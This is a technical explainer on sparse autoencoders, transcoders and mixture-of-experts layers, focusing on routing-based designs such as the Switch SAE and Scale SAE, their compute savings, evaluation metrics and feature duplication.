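# Routing-based sparse autoencoders and expert layers as built-in dictionaries

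## What sparse autoencoders and expert layers are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger, already trained network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers developed it to make language models easier to understand. An expert layer, or mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, is a part of the larger network that contains a collection of small networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. Engineers developed it to reduce the computation needed to run language models. Both select a few items out of many for each input, and since 2024 several groups have combined them or tried to use one for the other's purpose.

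### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an old model that much of this research still uses, it has 768 numbers per token.

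The feed-forward part computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. It expands the vector $h$ into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number separately, and projects the result back to the original size. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. The residual stream has no such coordinates, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, though it is reasonable to ask what an individual neuron means.

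Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for calling a neuron polysemantic. Distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and changing the neuron must alter the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

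The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

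Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours, an effect called interference. The reading is negative on the two more distant directions, and a ReLU, the common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes it. Rare features avoid much of the remaining interference because they seldom occur together. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, two given features are both present on only one input in a hundred. Larger spaces also have room for far more features than this two-dimensional example, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

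Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that the presence of polysemantic neurons does not establish this, and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also treat superposition as something that ordinary architectures permit rather than a necessary property of neural networks. If that is right, researchers can either untangle the features after training or build a model that tangles them less.

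### The TopK sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the first way. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then one can try to learn the stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave what has become a standard version, the TopK SAE. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let $n$, much larger than $d$, be the number of entries to learn. The first step encodes:

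$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, scores the result against all $n$ entries, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The second step decodes:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. The $n$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary. Each dictionary entry, which most papers call a feature, consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active. Column $j$ of the decoder is the direction of entry $j$. The entry is active when its score, computed with row $j$ of the encoder, is among the $k$ highest.

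Earlier SAEs used a ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty on the total size of $z$. That penalty reduces the number of active entries, but it also pushes the remaining activations towards zero, and researchers have to tune its strength. With TopK, they set the number of active entries directly by choosing $k$.

Dictionaries vary widely in size. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. The encoder does nearly all the computation, because it must score every entry to find the few that will be active. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 entries and $k = 32$, the encoder needs about 19 million multiplications per token, while a decoder that skips the inactive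 entries needs fewer than 25,000. Because of this imbalance, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits the dictionary and chooses one small part of it for each input.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead entries, which never become active. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of entries die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them.

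A dictionary that reconstructs well can still misrepresent the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for "starts with S" that fails to fire on the token "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Activating one entry where two would be correct makes the code sparser, which is what the SAE is trained to do. The first entry's failure to fire therefore comes from the SAE's objective and need not correspond to anything in the language model.

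### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to minimise $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$, where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, plus an L1 sparsity penalty.

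An SAE therefore decomposes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder decomposes the computation a layer performs. The transcoder is in effect a much wider feed-forward layer with few active neurons, trained to imitate a narrower one with many. Its features seem no less interpretable than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The samples are too small for that difference to mean much, but they do rule out transcoder features being much less interpretable.

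### The expert layer

In an ordinary, dense transformer every token passes through the whole of each feed-forward layer. An expert layer replaces that single network with $N$ separate ones, $E_1$ to $E_N$, and a router. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, set out the standard form. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to obtain one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

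$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h(x)_j}}$$

The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set written $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The weight $p_i(x)$ in the sum also makes the router trainable. Picking the top $k$ experts is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, but the router still gets a gradient through the weights of the chosen experts.

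Expert layers are attractive because they let a model hold many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Whole blocks of weights switch on or off together, so skipping them saves time on actual hardware, which handles scattered zeros badly. The idea dates from 1991. Its first large success in deep learning came in 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues put expert layers into translation and language models. Their largest version had 131,072 experts, but it generalised worse than smaller ones. Expert layers later became a common replacement for the feed-forward part of transformers, as in DeepSeek-V3.

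Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a handful of experts. This wastes hardware, because experts usually sit on different processors and the idle ones wait for the busy ones. It also harms training: an expert outside $\mathcal{T}$ receives no gradient for that token, so one that the router ignores cannot improve enough to be worth choosing. Designers therefore commonly add a load-balancing loss. The version that Mudide and colleagues took over from language models is

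$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of inputs in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With perfectly even use the sum comes to 1. If one expert takes everything with full confidence, it comes to $N$. The shares $f_i$ are counts and carry no gradient, so in practice the loss lowers the router's probabilities for whichever experts are busiest.

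Dead experts and dead dictionary entries are similar failures. Penalizing unequal use helps prevent dead experts, but it also makes experts less likely to match concepts one to one, which matters for interpretation, because some concepts occur in text more often than others. A TopK dictionary is under no comparable pressure.

### How researchers judge a dictionary

Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The error can only be interpreted alongside L0, the average number of active entries per input, because more active entries make reconstruction easier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, gives the usual range of L0 as 20 to 200. Dictionary size also matters. Gao and colleagues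 observe that an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry per input could store every possible activation separately, which would give perfect reconstruction without explaining the activations.

Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs for predicting the next token. One runs the model three times: normally, with $\hat{x}$ substituted for $x$, and with $x$ set to zero. If $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$ are the three prediction losses, then

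$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the SAE's reconstructions and 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9.0, or about 97%. The score is high mostly because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost anything looks good by comparison. Scores in the high nineties are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure, but Gao and colleagues estimated that, with the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

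Neither number measures whether a person could understand the entries. Researchers assess this with automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. In the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the first model receives 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked. It might describe a feature that fires on "return", "retreat" and "circle back" as tracking words for movement, often a return or reversal. In detection scoring, the second model receives the description and a new mix of passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. Two related methods test the description on individual tokens. In fuzzing, the second model judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. In the older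 simulation method, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token.

Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the description "stop" scored high on a simulation-style test. Detection helps by including passages where the feature does not fire, but if these are random, few of them will contain the word "stop", and the bad description would probably still score well.

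The scores also depend on the evaluation procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the describing model and the wording of the description. Together these choices affected the scores more than the SAE's architecture did, on every metric and both models tested. Even for detection, the most stable metric, the corpus alone accounted for 50% of the variance on one of the models, while the architecture accounted for 11%.

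In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automated score five times on one SAE and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. That score is an average over many features, and it can be stable even when individual features change rank, as van der Ben and colleagues found. Chanin also found that the score could not separate four variants of one SAE design, whereas reconstruction metrics could. A difference in mean detection score deserves some weight if one team scored both systems the same way, but very little if the scores come from different papers.

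### Two sparse choices

Some of these measures apply to expert layers better than others. An expert layer is part of the model, so there is no reconstruction to check, and any performance lost to sparsity appears in the model's own prediction loss. Detection scoring still applies because it needs only a unit that is active on some inputs and inactive on others, but it is the least reliable of the measures.

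A dictionary entry contributes one fixed direction, scaled by a single number, and may be an artefact of the fit. An expert is part of the model's own computation, so it certainly exists, but it is a whole network whose output can point in many directions, and nothing in the standard design makes it represent a single concept. MoE-X, an expert architecture meant to be interpretable, reduces this difference by writing an expert layer as one wide sparse layer, which is also roughly what a transcoder is.

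Sparse autoencoders and expert layers may be the same kind of object, except that a sparse autoencoder is fitted after the model is trained and expert layers are learned during training. If so, a model with the right expert layers would already contain its dictionary, and nobody would have to fit one afterwards and wonder how much of it belongs to the model.

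## Switch SAE: one small dictionary chosen for each input

In 2024 there were good reasons to think that sparse autoencoders would have to become enormous. Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimated that covering everything the model represents would probably take orders of magnitude more. Gao and colleagues had found that larger models need more entries to reach the same reconstruction error. In a LessWrong post in July 2024, a few months before their paper, Mudide and colleagues concluded that future models would need dictionaries of several billion entries, and that smaller dictionaries might miss the features that matter most for safety, such as those for deception or security vulnerabilities.

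The obstacle was the compute needed to train an SAE. Each batch takes six large computations: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the activations between them and the offset. Gao and colleagues had written code that skips inactive entries in five of the six, but the encoder's forward pass has to score every entry.

That pass also uses memory. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a dictionary of 24,576 entries, the scores alone are 201 million numbers, which take 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. With a million entries, they would take 34 gigabytes.

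### How wide dense dictionaries are now

Most dense SAEs that researchers share today have far fewer than a billion entries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 entries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It goes up to a million entries only on the residual stream, at four layers per model. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) has 544 SAEs, with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 entries for every layer of seven models. People who use these suites want a dictionary for each layer, often at several levels of sparsity, and much of the budget therefore goes into training many dictionaries. He and colleagues used 14 data-centre GPUs for a suite with at most 65,000 entries per dictionary, and they still call such work highly resource-intensive.

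A single wide dictionary is easier to train than it used to be. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a dense SAE with 1,048,576 entries on one H100 GPU that was also running the language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds, so training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. The run was a 200-step demonstration, and the researcher measured quality only for dictionaries of up to 524,288 entries.

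The timings support the premise that widening the dictionary takes a lot of compute. With one set of number formats, the time per step grew almost exactly in proportion to the width, from 0.127 seconds at 262,144 entries to 0.255 at 524,288 and 0.384 at 786,432.

The benefit of the extra width is less clear. chanind-goodfire also scored dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 entries on 113 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier can use only a handful of dictionary entries. The average scores all fell between 0.775 and 0.792, a spread smaller than the difference of about 0.028 that the benchmark can detect. This standard benchmark therefore gives no support for larger dictionaries over a sixteenfold range of widths. The result doesn't refute the case for billions of entries, however, because that case rests on rare concepts and the benchmark rewards only entries for the concepts in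 its tasks.

### Choosing an expert dictionary

The Switch SAE avoids the dense pass by deciding first which part of the dictionary to look in. Its name comes from the Switch layer, an expert layer that sends each token to a single expert. Mudide and colleagues put TopK SAEs in the place of the experts. They divide a dictionary of $n$ entries into $N$ expert dictionaries of $n/N$ entries each, and add a router. Given an activation vector $x$, the router subtracts a learned offset $b_r$, scores the experts and turns the scores into probabilities:

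$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_r(x - b_r)\big)$$

The expert with the highest probability, $i^* = \arg\max_i p_i(x)$, handles the input, and the others do nothing. Each expert is a small TopK SAE without an offset of its own:

$$E_i(u) = W^{\text{dec}}_i\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_i u\big)$$

All $k$ active entries therefore come from the same expert dictionary. The last step multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability:

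$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Suppose there are three experts and the router scores them 3, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the first expert runs, and the SAE multiplies its output by about 0.84 before adding the offset back.

Shrinking a reconstruction seems like a strange thing to do, but, as in other expert layers, the router learns from the error only through this factor. The squared error changes with $p_{i^*}$ at the rate

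$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_{i^*}} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = -2\,(x - \hat{x}) \cdot E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

Training raises the router's probability for the chosen expert if the expert's output points towards what is still missing from the reconstruction, and lowers it if the output overshoots. Multiplying by this probability shrinks the expert's output. The expert can compensate by making its activations larger, but only on average, because the probability varies from input to input.

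The router's gradient depends only on the chosen expert's output, so it carries no information about whether another expert would have done better on the same input. The router can find a better expert only after its scores have shifted enough to select that expert.

To keep a few experts from taking everything, the training loss includes the load-balancing loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ from language models, with a weight $\alpha$:

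$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

After trying a range of values, Mudide and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. With even use, the term adds 3 to the loss. If one of 32 experts took half of all inputs, the other 31 shared the rest evenly, and the router's average probabilities matched those shares, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ would be about 8.3 and add about 25. The router can still assign nearly all the probability to one expert on each input, because the term depends only on averages over the batch.

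Mudide and colleagues found that load balancing also improves a Switch SAE's reconstructions, presumably because entries in an expert that never runs are wasted. When Louka Ewington-Pitsos trained a Switch SAE on GPT-2 small for *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* (2024), more than 30% of the entries were dead until he added the balancing term.

### What the routing saves

The main experiments use GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$. Splitting a dictionary of 24,576 entries among 32 experts gives each expert 768 entries. The number of weights used to process one token is as follows:

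| | TopK SAE | Switch SAE, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Router | none | 24,576 |
| Encoder | 18,874,368 | 589,824 |
| Decoder | 18,874,368 | 589,824 |
| Offsets | 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | 37,749,504 | 1,205,760 |

For each input, the Switch SAE uses about 1.2 million weights, roughly 31 times fewer than the TopK SAE's about 37.7 million. This count includes the full decoder in both designs. A decoder that skips inactive entries uses very few weights in either design, but the ratio barely changes, to 29.5 with $k = 32$.

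The router's own compute matters more. In general the count is about $d(2n/N + N)$, where the first term shrinks as experts are added and the second, from the router, grows. In their LessWrong post, Mudide and colleagues say that 128 experts reduce compute by up to 128 times, but including the router lowers the figure for this dictionary to about 96. The total is lowest at $N = \sqrt{2n}$, about 222 experts here, and adding more makes the SAE slower. For a dictionary of a billion entries the same formula gives about 45,000 experts, so at the sizes the authors had in mind, the SAE could use many more than 128 before slowing down. They also suggest a hierarchy of routers, which would raise the limit further.

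A Switch SAE keeps fewer scores in memory for each token than a dense SAE of the same width, but it has as many weights. Since a batch contains inputs for every expert, training also requires as many gradients and as many of the running averages that the optimizer stores for each weight. The million-entry SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 4.83 billion weights, and chanind-goodfire found that memory limits the width. A billion entries for the same model would take about 4.6 trillion weights, or 9 terabytes at two bytes each, with or without a router. Routing reduces the compute needed to use such a dictionary, but the dictionary still has to be spread over a large number of GPUs.

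The saving is clearer after training, because a finished SAE needs no gradients or optimizer. Mudide and colleagues also care about this case because they expect that monitoring an advanced model will require running SAEs alongside it all the time, and that AI companies may refuse if this slows the model down much.

### Clock time

Readers of the LessWrong post quickly pointed out that counting weights doesn't measure speed. One asked whether the SAE also trained faster in actual time, since memory traffic can slow a GPU as much as arithmetic does. The same commenter read the released code as running the encoder over the whole dictionary and then masking out everything outside the chosen expert. Code like that does all the work of a dense encoder, so the compute shown in the paper's graphs would be a calculation of what a proper implementation should need. The commenter thought that the findings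 about the learned features would still hold, and so would the scaling results for anyone who wrote code that skipped the unused experts. That seems right, because masking the unused experts gives the same output as skipping them.

In his reply, Mudide did not dispute this reading of the code. He wrote that he had trained TopK SAEs of several widths on a single GPU and that the wider ones took substantially longer, so he believed the encoder pass was a major bottleneck in clock time. He added that a Switch SAE saves memory because it does not need to store every score, and that he was working on a version that places experts on separate processors. His reply is evidence that dense SAEs slow down with width, which the Goodfire timings confirm, but it includes no timing of a Switch SAE.

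Ewington-Pitsos supplied one a month later, at the sizes in the table. On a cloud machine with a small 16-gigabyte GPU, he processed about 50 megabytes of stored activations per second with a TopK SAE and about 550 with a Switch SAE. At about 350 tokens per megabyte, those rates are roughly 17,500 and 190,000 tokens per second. The Switch SAE processed 300 million tokens in 26 minutes, while the TopK SAE would have needed nearly five hours.

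The arithmetic implies a 31-fold speedup, but the measured speedup was about 11-fold. Some shortfall is expected because small matrix multiplications use a GPU less efficiently than large ones, and sorting tokens by expert takes time. Data loading may also have slowed the run, since his early profiling put the ceiling for this SAE at around 800 megabytes per second, which would be a 16-fold speedup. This is one informal measurement on one modest GPU, and the ratio could be quite different on an H100. Still, code that merely masked a dense encoder would not have produced an 11-fold speedup.

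### Equal compute and equal width

Mudide and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, using about 820 million tokens of web text (100,000 batches of 8,192 tokens). For comparison, they trained TopK SAEs, older ReLU SAEs, and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. They also ran experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a more recent Google model, and on the outputs of feed-forward and attention parts.

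How Switch SAEs compare with dense SAEs depends on what is held equal. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both do the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per token. The dense SAEs had 24,576 entries, while the Switch SAEs had 2, 4 or 8 experts with 24,576 entries each, for up to 196,608 in total. The Switch SAEs beat all three dense designs at every level of sparsity, in both reconstruction error and loss recovered, and improved further with more experts. They also took fewer than 20,000 training steps to reach the error that the TopK SAE reached after 100,000. Across SAEs of many sizes, Mudide and colleagues found that a Switch SAE needs about a tenth of the compute of a TopK SAE to reach the same error.

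The result reversed when every SAE had the same total width of 24,576 entries. The Switch SAEs divided these entries among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, and all of them did worse than the TopK SAE on both measures. They still compared well with the weaker designs. The 16-expert Switch SAE beat the Gated SAE on both measures, and the 64-expert one beat the ReLU SAE on both, while doing a small fraction of the arithmetic.

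An entry in a Switch SAE is less useful than an entry in a dense SAE, but it takes much less compute to run, so a Switch SAE can have many more entries for the same compute. The FLOP-matched Switch SAE with 8 experts had eight times as many entries as the dense SAE it was compared with, which probably explains most of its advantage, including the faster learning. This tradeoff is reasonable when compute is the main constraint but poor when memory is, and the Goodfire experiments suggest that memory often runs out first.

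It is also unclear how far these results extend to larger dictionaries. The largest of these GPT-2 dictionaries has 196,608 entries, fewer than the ones McDougall and colleagues trained densely on every layer of much larger models. The case for Switch SAEs with a billion entries requires extrapolating over nearly four orders of magnitude in dictionary size.

Mudide and colleagues report that Switch SAEs also did clearly worse on feed-forward and attention outputs. This is a practical limitation, because Gemma Scope 2 and the suite from He and colleagues both include SAEs for those outputs as well as for the residual stream. It also complicates any comparison with expert layers, which replace the feed-forward part of the model.

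### Why the same feature turns up in several experts

Three features, A, B and C, are enough to show the cause of the loss at equal width. Suppose every input contains exactly two of them. A dense dictionary needs three entries, one per feature, and with $k = 2$ it reconstructs every input.

Suppose that each expert dictionary has two slots and only one expert can run per input. Handling inputs with A and B, B and C, or A and C then requires three experts, one for each pair. Together they have six slots and store every feature twice. With only two experts, say one for A and B and one for B and C, an input with A and C would lose one of its features whichever expert the router chose.

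When features combine freely, a Switch SAE can therefore either store copies of features, which uses up slots, or leave a feature out of the reconstruction. Training will lead to whichever mixture of the two gives the lowest error.

Features that occur with every kind of input cause the most duplication, because every expert needs a copy. With 32 experts, a hundred such features would take up 3,200 slots, or 13% of a dictionary of 24,576. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised this problem, giving the example of a feature tied to the start of a text, and suggested keeping one expert permanently on to hold the common features. Mudide agreed that choosing a single expert forces redundancy.

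Another reader worried about pairs of features that rarely occur together. If the entry for being inside a parenthesis and the entry for planning a coup are in different experts, only one can be active when both apply. The reader guessed that each expert might learn slightly specialised versions of similar features, so the expert with the parenthesis entry would also have an entry for words related to coups. Mudide called the concern completely valid and described the work as mainly a proof of concept.

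Mudide and colleagues found that between 5% and 10% of the entries in a Switch SAE were near-duplicates of another entry. In a dictionary of 24,576 entries, that is about 1,200 to 2,500. With 32 experts, this would be roughly 40 to 75 features copied into every expert, or a larger number copied into only a few.

This much duplication probably does not explain the whole gap at equal width, since a TopK SAE that lost a tenth of its entries would get only slightly worse. Some of the rest may come from features that are missing because they sit in an expert that did not run. Some may also come from the specialised versions that the LessWrong reader had in mind, which may point in directions just different enough not to be counted as near-duplicates. Nobody has separated these effects. In the experiments for *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), every setting with two or more active experts had a much lower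 share of near-duplicates than the setting with one.

Mudide and colleagues noticed that Switch SAEs do particularly well when $k$ is small, which also fits the account in terms of combinations. An input with 8 active features contains 28 pairs that have to share an expert, while an input with 64 contains 2,016. The authors took the small-$k$ result as a sign that the features that matter most for a given activation tend to lie in the same cluster. If so, the router reflects some real structure in how features occur together, and each expert's dictionary is roughly a group of related features. They left open how the router's directions relate to the dictionary entries of the selected experts. One commenter wondered whether the router is just a coarse summary of the encoder that a dense SAE would have learned.

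### What routing does to the meaning of an entry

Mudide and colleagues also ran detection scoring. With Switch features, the scoring model correctly identified more of the passages where the feature was active (true positives) than it did with TopK features, but fewer of the passages where the feature was inactive (true negatives).

The architecture of the Switch SAE may explain this pattern, though this is a conjecture. An entry can be active only if the router has picked its expert. Suppose that several experts each have an entry for parentheses. The one in expert 7 is active only on parentheses in the kind of text that goes to expert 7. The describing model is given passages where that entry fired and labels it "parentheses", which is too broad. The scoring model then wrongly predicts that the entry will be active on a passage with parentheses that went to expert 12.

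If this is correct, the description is accurate about the concept but wrong about when the entry fires. This error matters little to someone browsing a dictionary to learn what a model represents. It is more serious for monitoring, which was part of the motivation for SAEs that need less compute. Someone monitoring for a concept would have to find every copy of its entry, and would still miss the concept whenever the router picked an expert without a copy.

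## Scale SAE: several small dictionaries active at once

A Switch SAE runs a single expert dictionary on each input, so it has to store copies of features that occur in many kinds of text. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Zhen Xu, Zhen Tan and colleagues treat this duplication as the design's central defect. They argue that the experts fail to specialise and learn the same features as one another, and that entries become polysemantic again, such as one that responds strongly to both "travel" and "boxer". Their alternative, the Scale SAE, runs several experts on each input (multiple expert activation) and rescales part of each expert's encoder (feature scaling).

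### Running several experts on one input

The router computes probabilities in the same way as before, but now selects the $e$ experts with the highest ones, a set written $\mathcal{T}$. Each selected expert scores its own entries, $f_i = W^{\text{enc}}_i x$. A single TopK then runs over all of these scores together:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} f_{ij} & \text{if } f_{ij} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores in } \mathcal{T} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

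The reconstruction adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i z_i$$

No expert has a fixed quota of active entries. If one expert has the 20 highest scores and $k$ is 32, at least 20 of the 32 active entries come from that expert.

The example with features A, B and C shows why running several experts at once should help. A Switch SAE needed six slots to cover every pair. If each expert instead has one slot and two experts run at a time, three experts, one for each feature, cover every pair with three slots and no copies. The SAE still scores only two entries per input.

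Xu and colleagues divide 24,576 entries among 64, 128 or 256 experts and run 2, 4 or 8 of them, respectively, so the SAE always scores 768 entries per token. A Switch SAE that divides the same 24,576 entries among 32 experts also scores 768, but it can only choose among 32 fixed blocks. Scale SAE can choose among 2,016 combinations with 2 of 64 experts, about 10.7 million with 4 of 128, and about 410 trillion with 8 of 256.

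The router also learns more from each input, because it gets a gradient for each of the $e$ experts that ran and can shift probability toward those that helped more.

This flexibility makes the router larger. In the three-feature example, the router has to detect A, B and C itself, which is the encoder's job. If each expert held one entry, a dictionary of 24,576 entries would need 24,576 router directions, as many as the dense encoder that routing is meant to avoid. With 256 experts, the router for GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, a third as many as the selected experts' encoders combined. Xu and colleagues describe their design as intermediate between a single-expert SAE and a dense one, which seems right.

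Running several experts also doesn't fully solve the problem of features that occur everywhere. An expert that is always active could hold these features, but the Scale SAE keeps the load-balancing loss, which discourages the router from always choosing the same expert.

### Feature scaling

The second change addresses what Xu and colleagues call activation collapse, in which very different inputs keep activating the same few experts and entries. Let $w_{ij}$ be the encoder row for entry $j$ of expert $i$, and let $\bar{w}_i$ be the average of all the rows in that expert. Feature scaling replaces each row with

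$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \bar{w}_i + (1 + \omega)\,(w_{ij} - \bar{w}_i)$$

where $\omega$ is a number learned in training. If $\omega$ is positive, the rows move away from their average and become less alike. The paper calls the average the low-frequency component and the deviations the high-frequency component. The terms come from signal processing, where earlier work had found that amplifying high frequencies stops a transformer's representations from becoming too uniform. There is no literal frequency here, since the entries of an expert have no order.

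Within one expert, the average row adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which entries rank highest. It does affect the ranking when one TopK selects from several experts. Suppose the average row contributes 4 to the scores in one expert and 1 in another. The first has two entries that deviate by +0.5 and −0.5, and the second has two that deviate by +2 and −2. The scores are then 4.5 and 3.5 in the first expert and 3 and −1 in the second, so with $k = 2$ TopK selects both entries from the first. With $\omega = 1$ the deviations double, the scores become 5 and 3 in the first expert and 5 and −3 in the second, and TopK selects one entry from each.

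This fits the paper's findings that $\omega$ settles at a positive value and is larger when more experts are active. But the positive value is weaker evidence than it looks, because feature scaling can't produce any encoder that ordinary training couldn't reach by learning larger deviations. Any contribution it makes must come from its effect on training, where a change to the deviations now moves the encoder $1 + \omega$ times as far.

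Xu and colleagues also tried two other ways of splitting the encoder. Using the identity matrix in place of the average gave clearly higher error. A learned matrix did about as well as the average, so they kept the average, which is simpler.

### Reconstruction results

The experiments use layer 8 of GPT-2 and 100,000 training steps on web text. The Scale SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the TopK, Gated and Switch SAEs at every sparsity level tested. Its error was 37% lower than the next-best baseline's at an L0 of 32, 42% lower at 64 and 43% lower at 128.

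Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The Scale SAE again had the lowest error in nearly every setting. Loss recovered was much closer on this data, with the TopK SAE slightly ahead at four or fewer active entries and the Scale SAE slightly ahead at eight or more. A large reduction in squared error therefore does not necessarily improve the language model's performance with the reconstruction by a similar amount.

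The Scale SAE also scored higher than every baseline on automated interpretability, with Llama 3 judging all the designs by the same procedure.

The paper's abstract instead reports 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing mixture-of-experts SAEs, but neither figure appears in the detailed results. The only such SAE among the baselines is the Switch SAE, which did no better than TopK, so Scale SAE's error should be at least 37% lower than Switch SAE's at an L0 of 32 or more. The 24% may be an average that includes very sparse settings, where the advantage is smaller. The 99% may come from comparing the share of near-duplicate entries with one expert to the share with several, in a favourable setting. The 37% to 43% figures are better to use because they come with a stated sparsity and kind of baseline.

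To find out which change matters, Xu and colleagues varied the number of active experts. With one, the error was always high and training was unstable. With two or more, the error was much lower, and it was similar for 2, 4 and 8 experts. With 16, performance dropped sharply at some sparsity levels until they added feature scaling, which reduced the error for that setting by 10.9% on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding the second expert, and feature scaling mainly helps when many experts are active.

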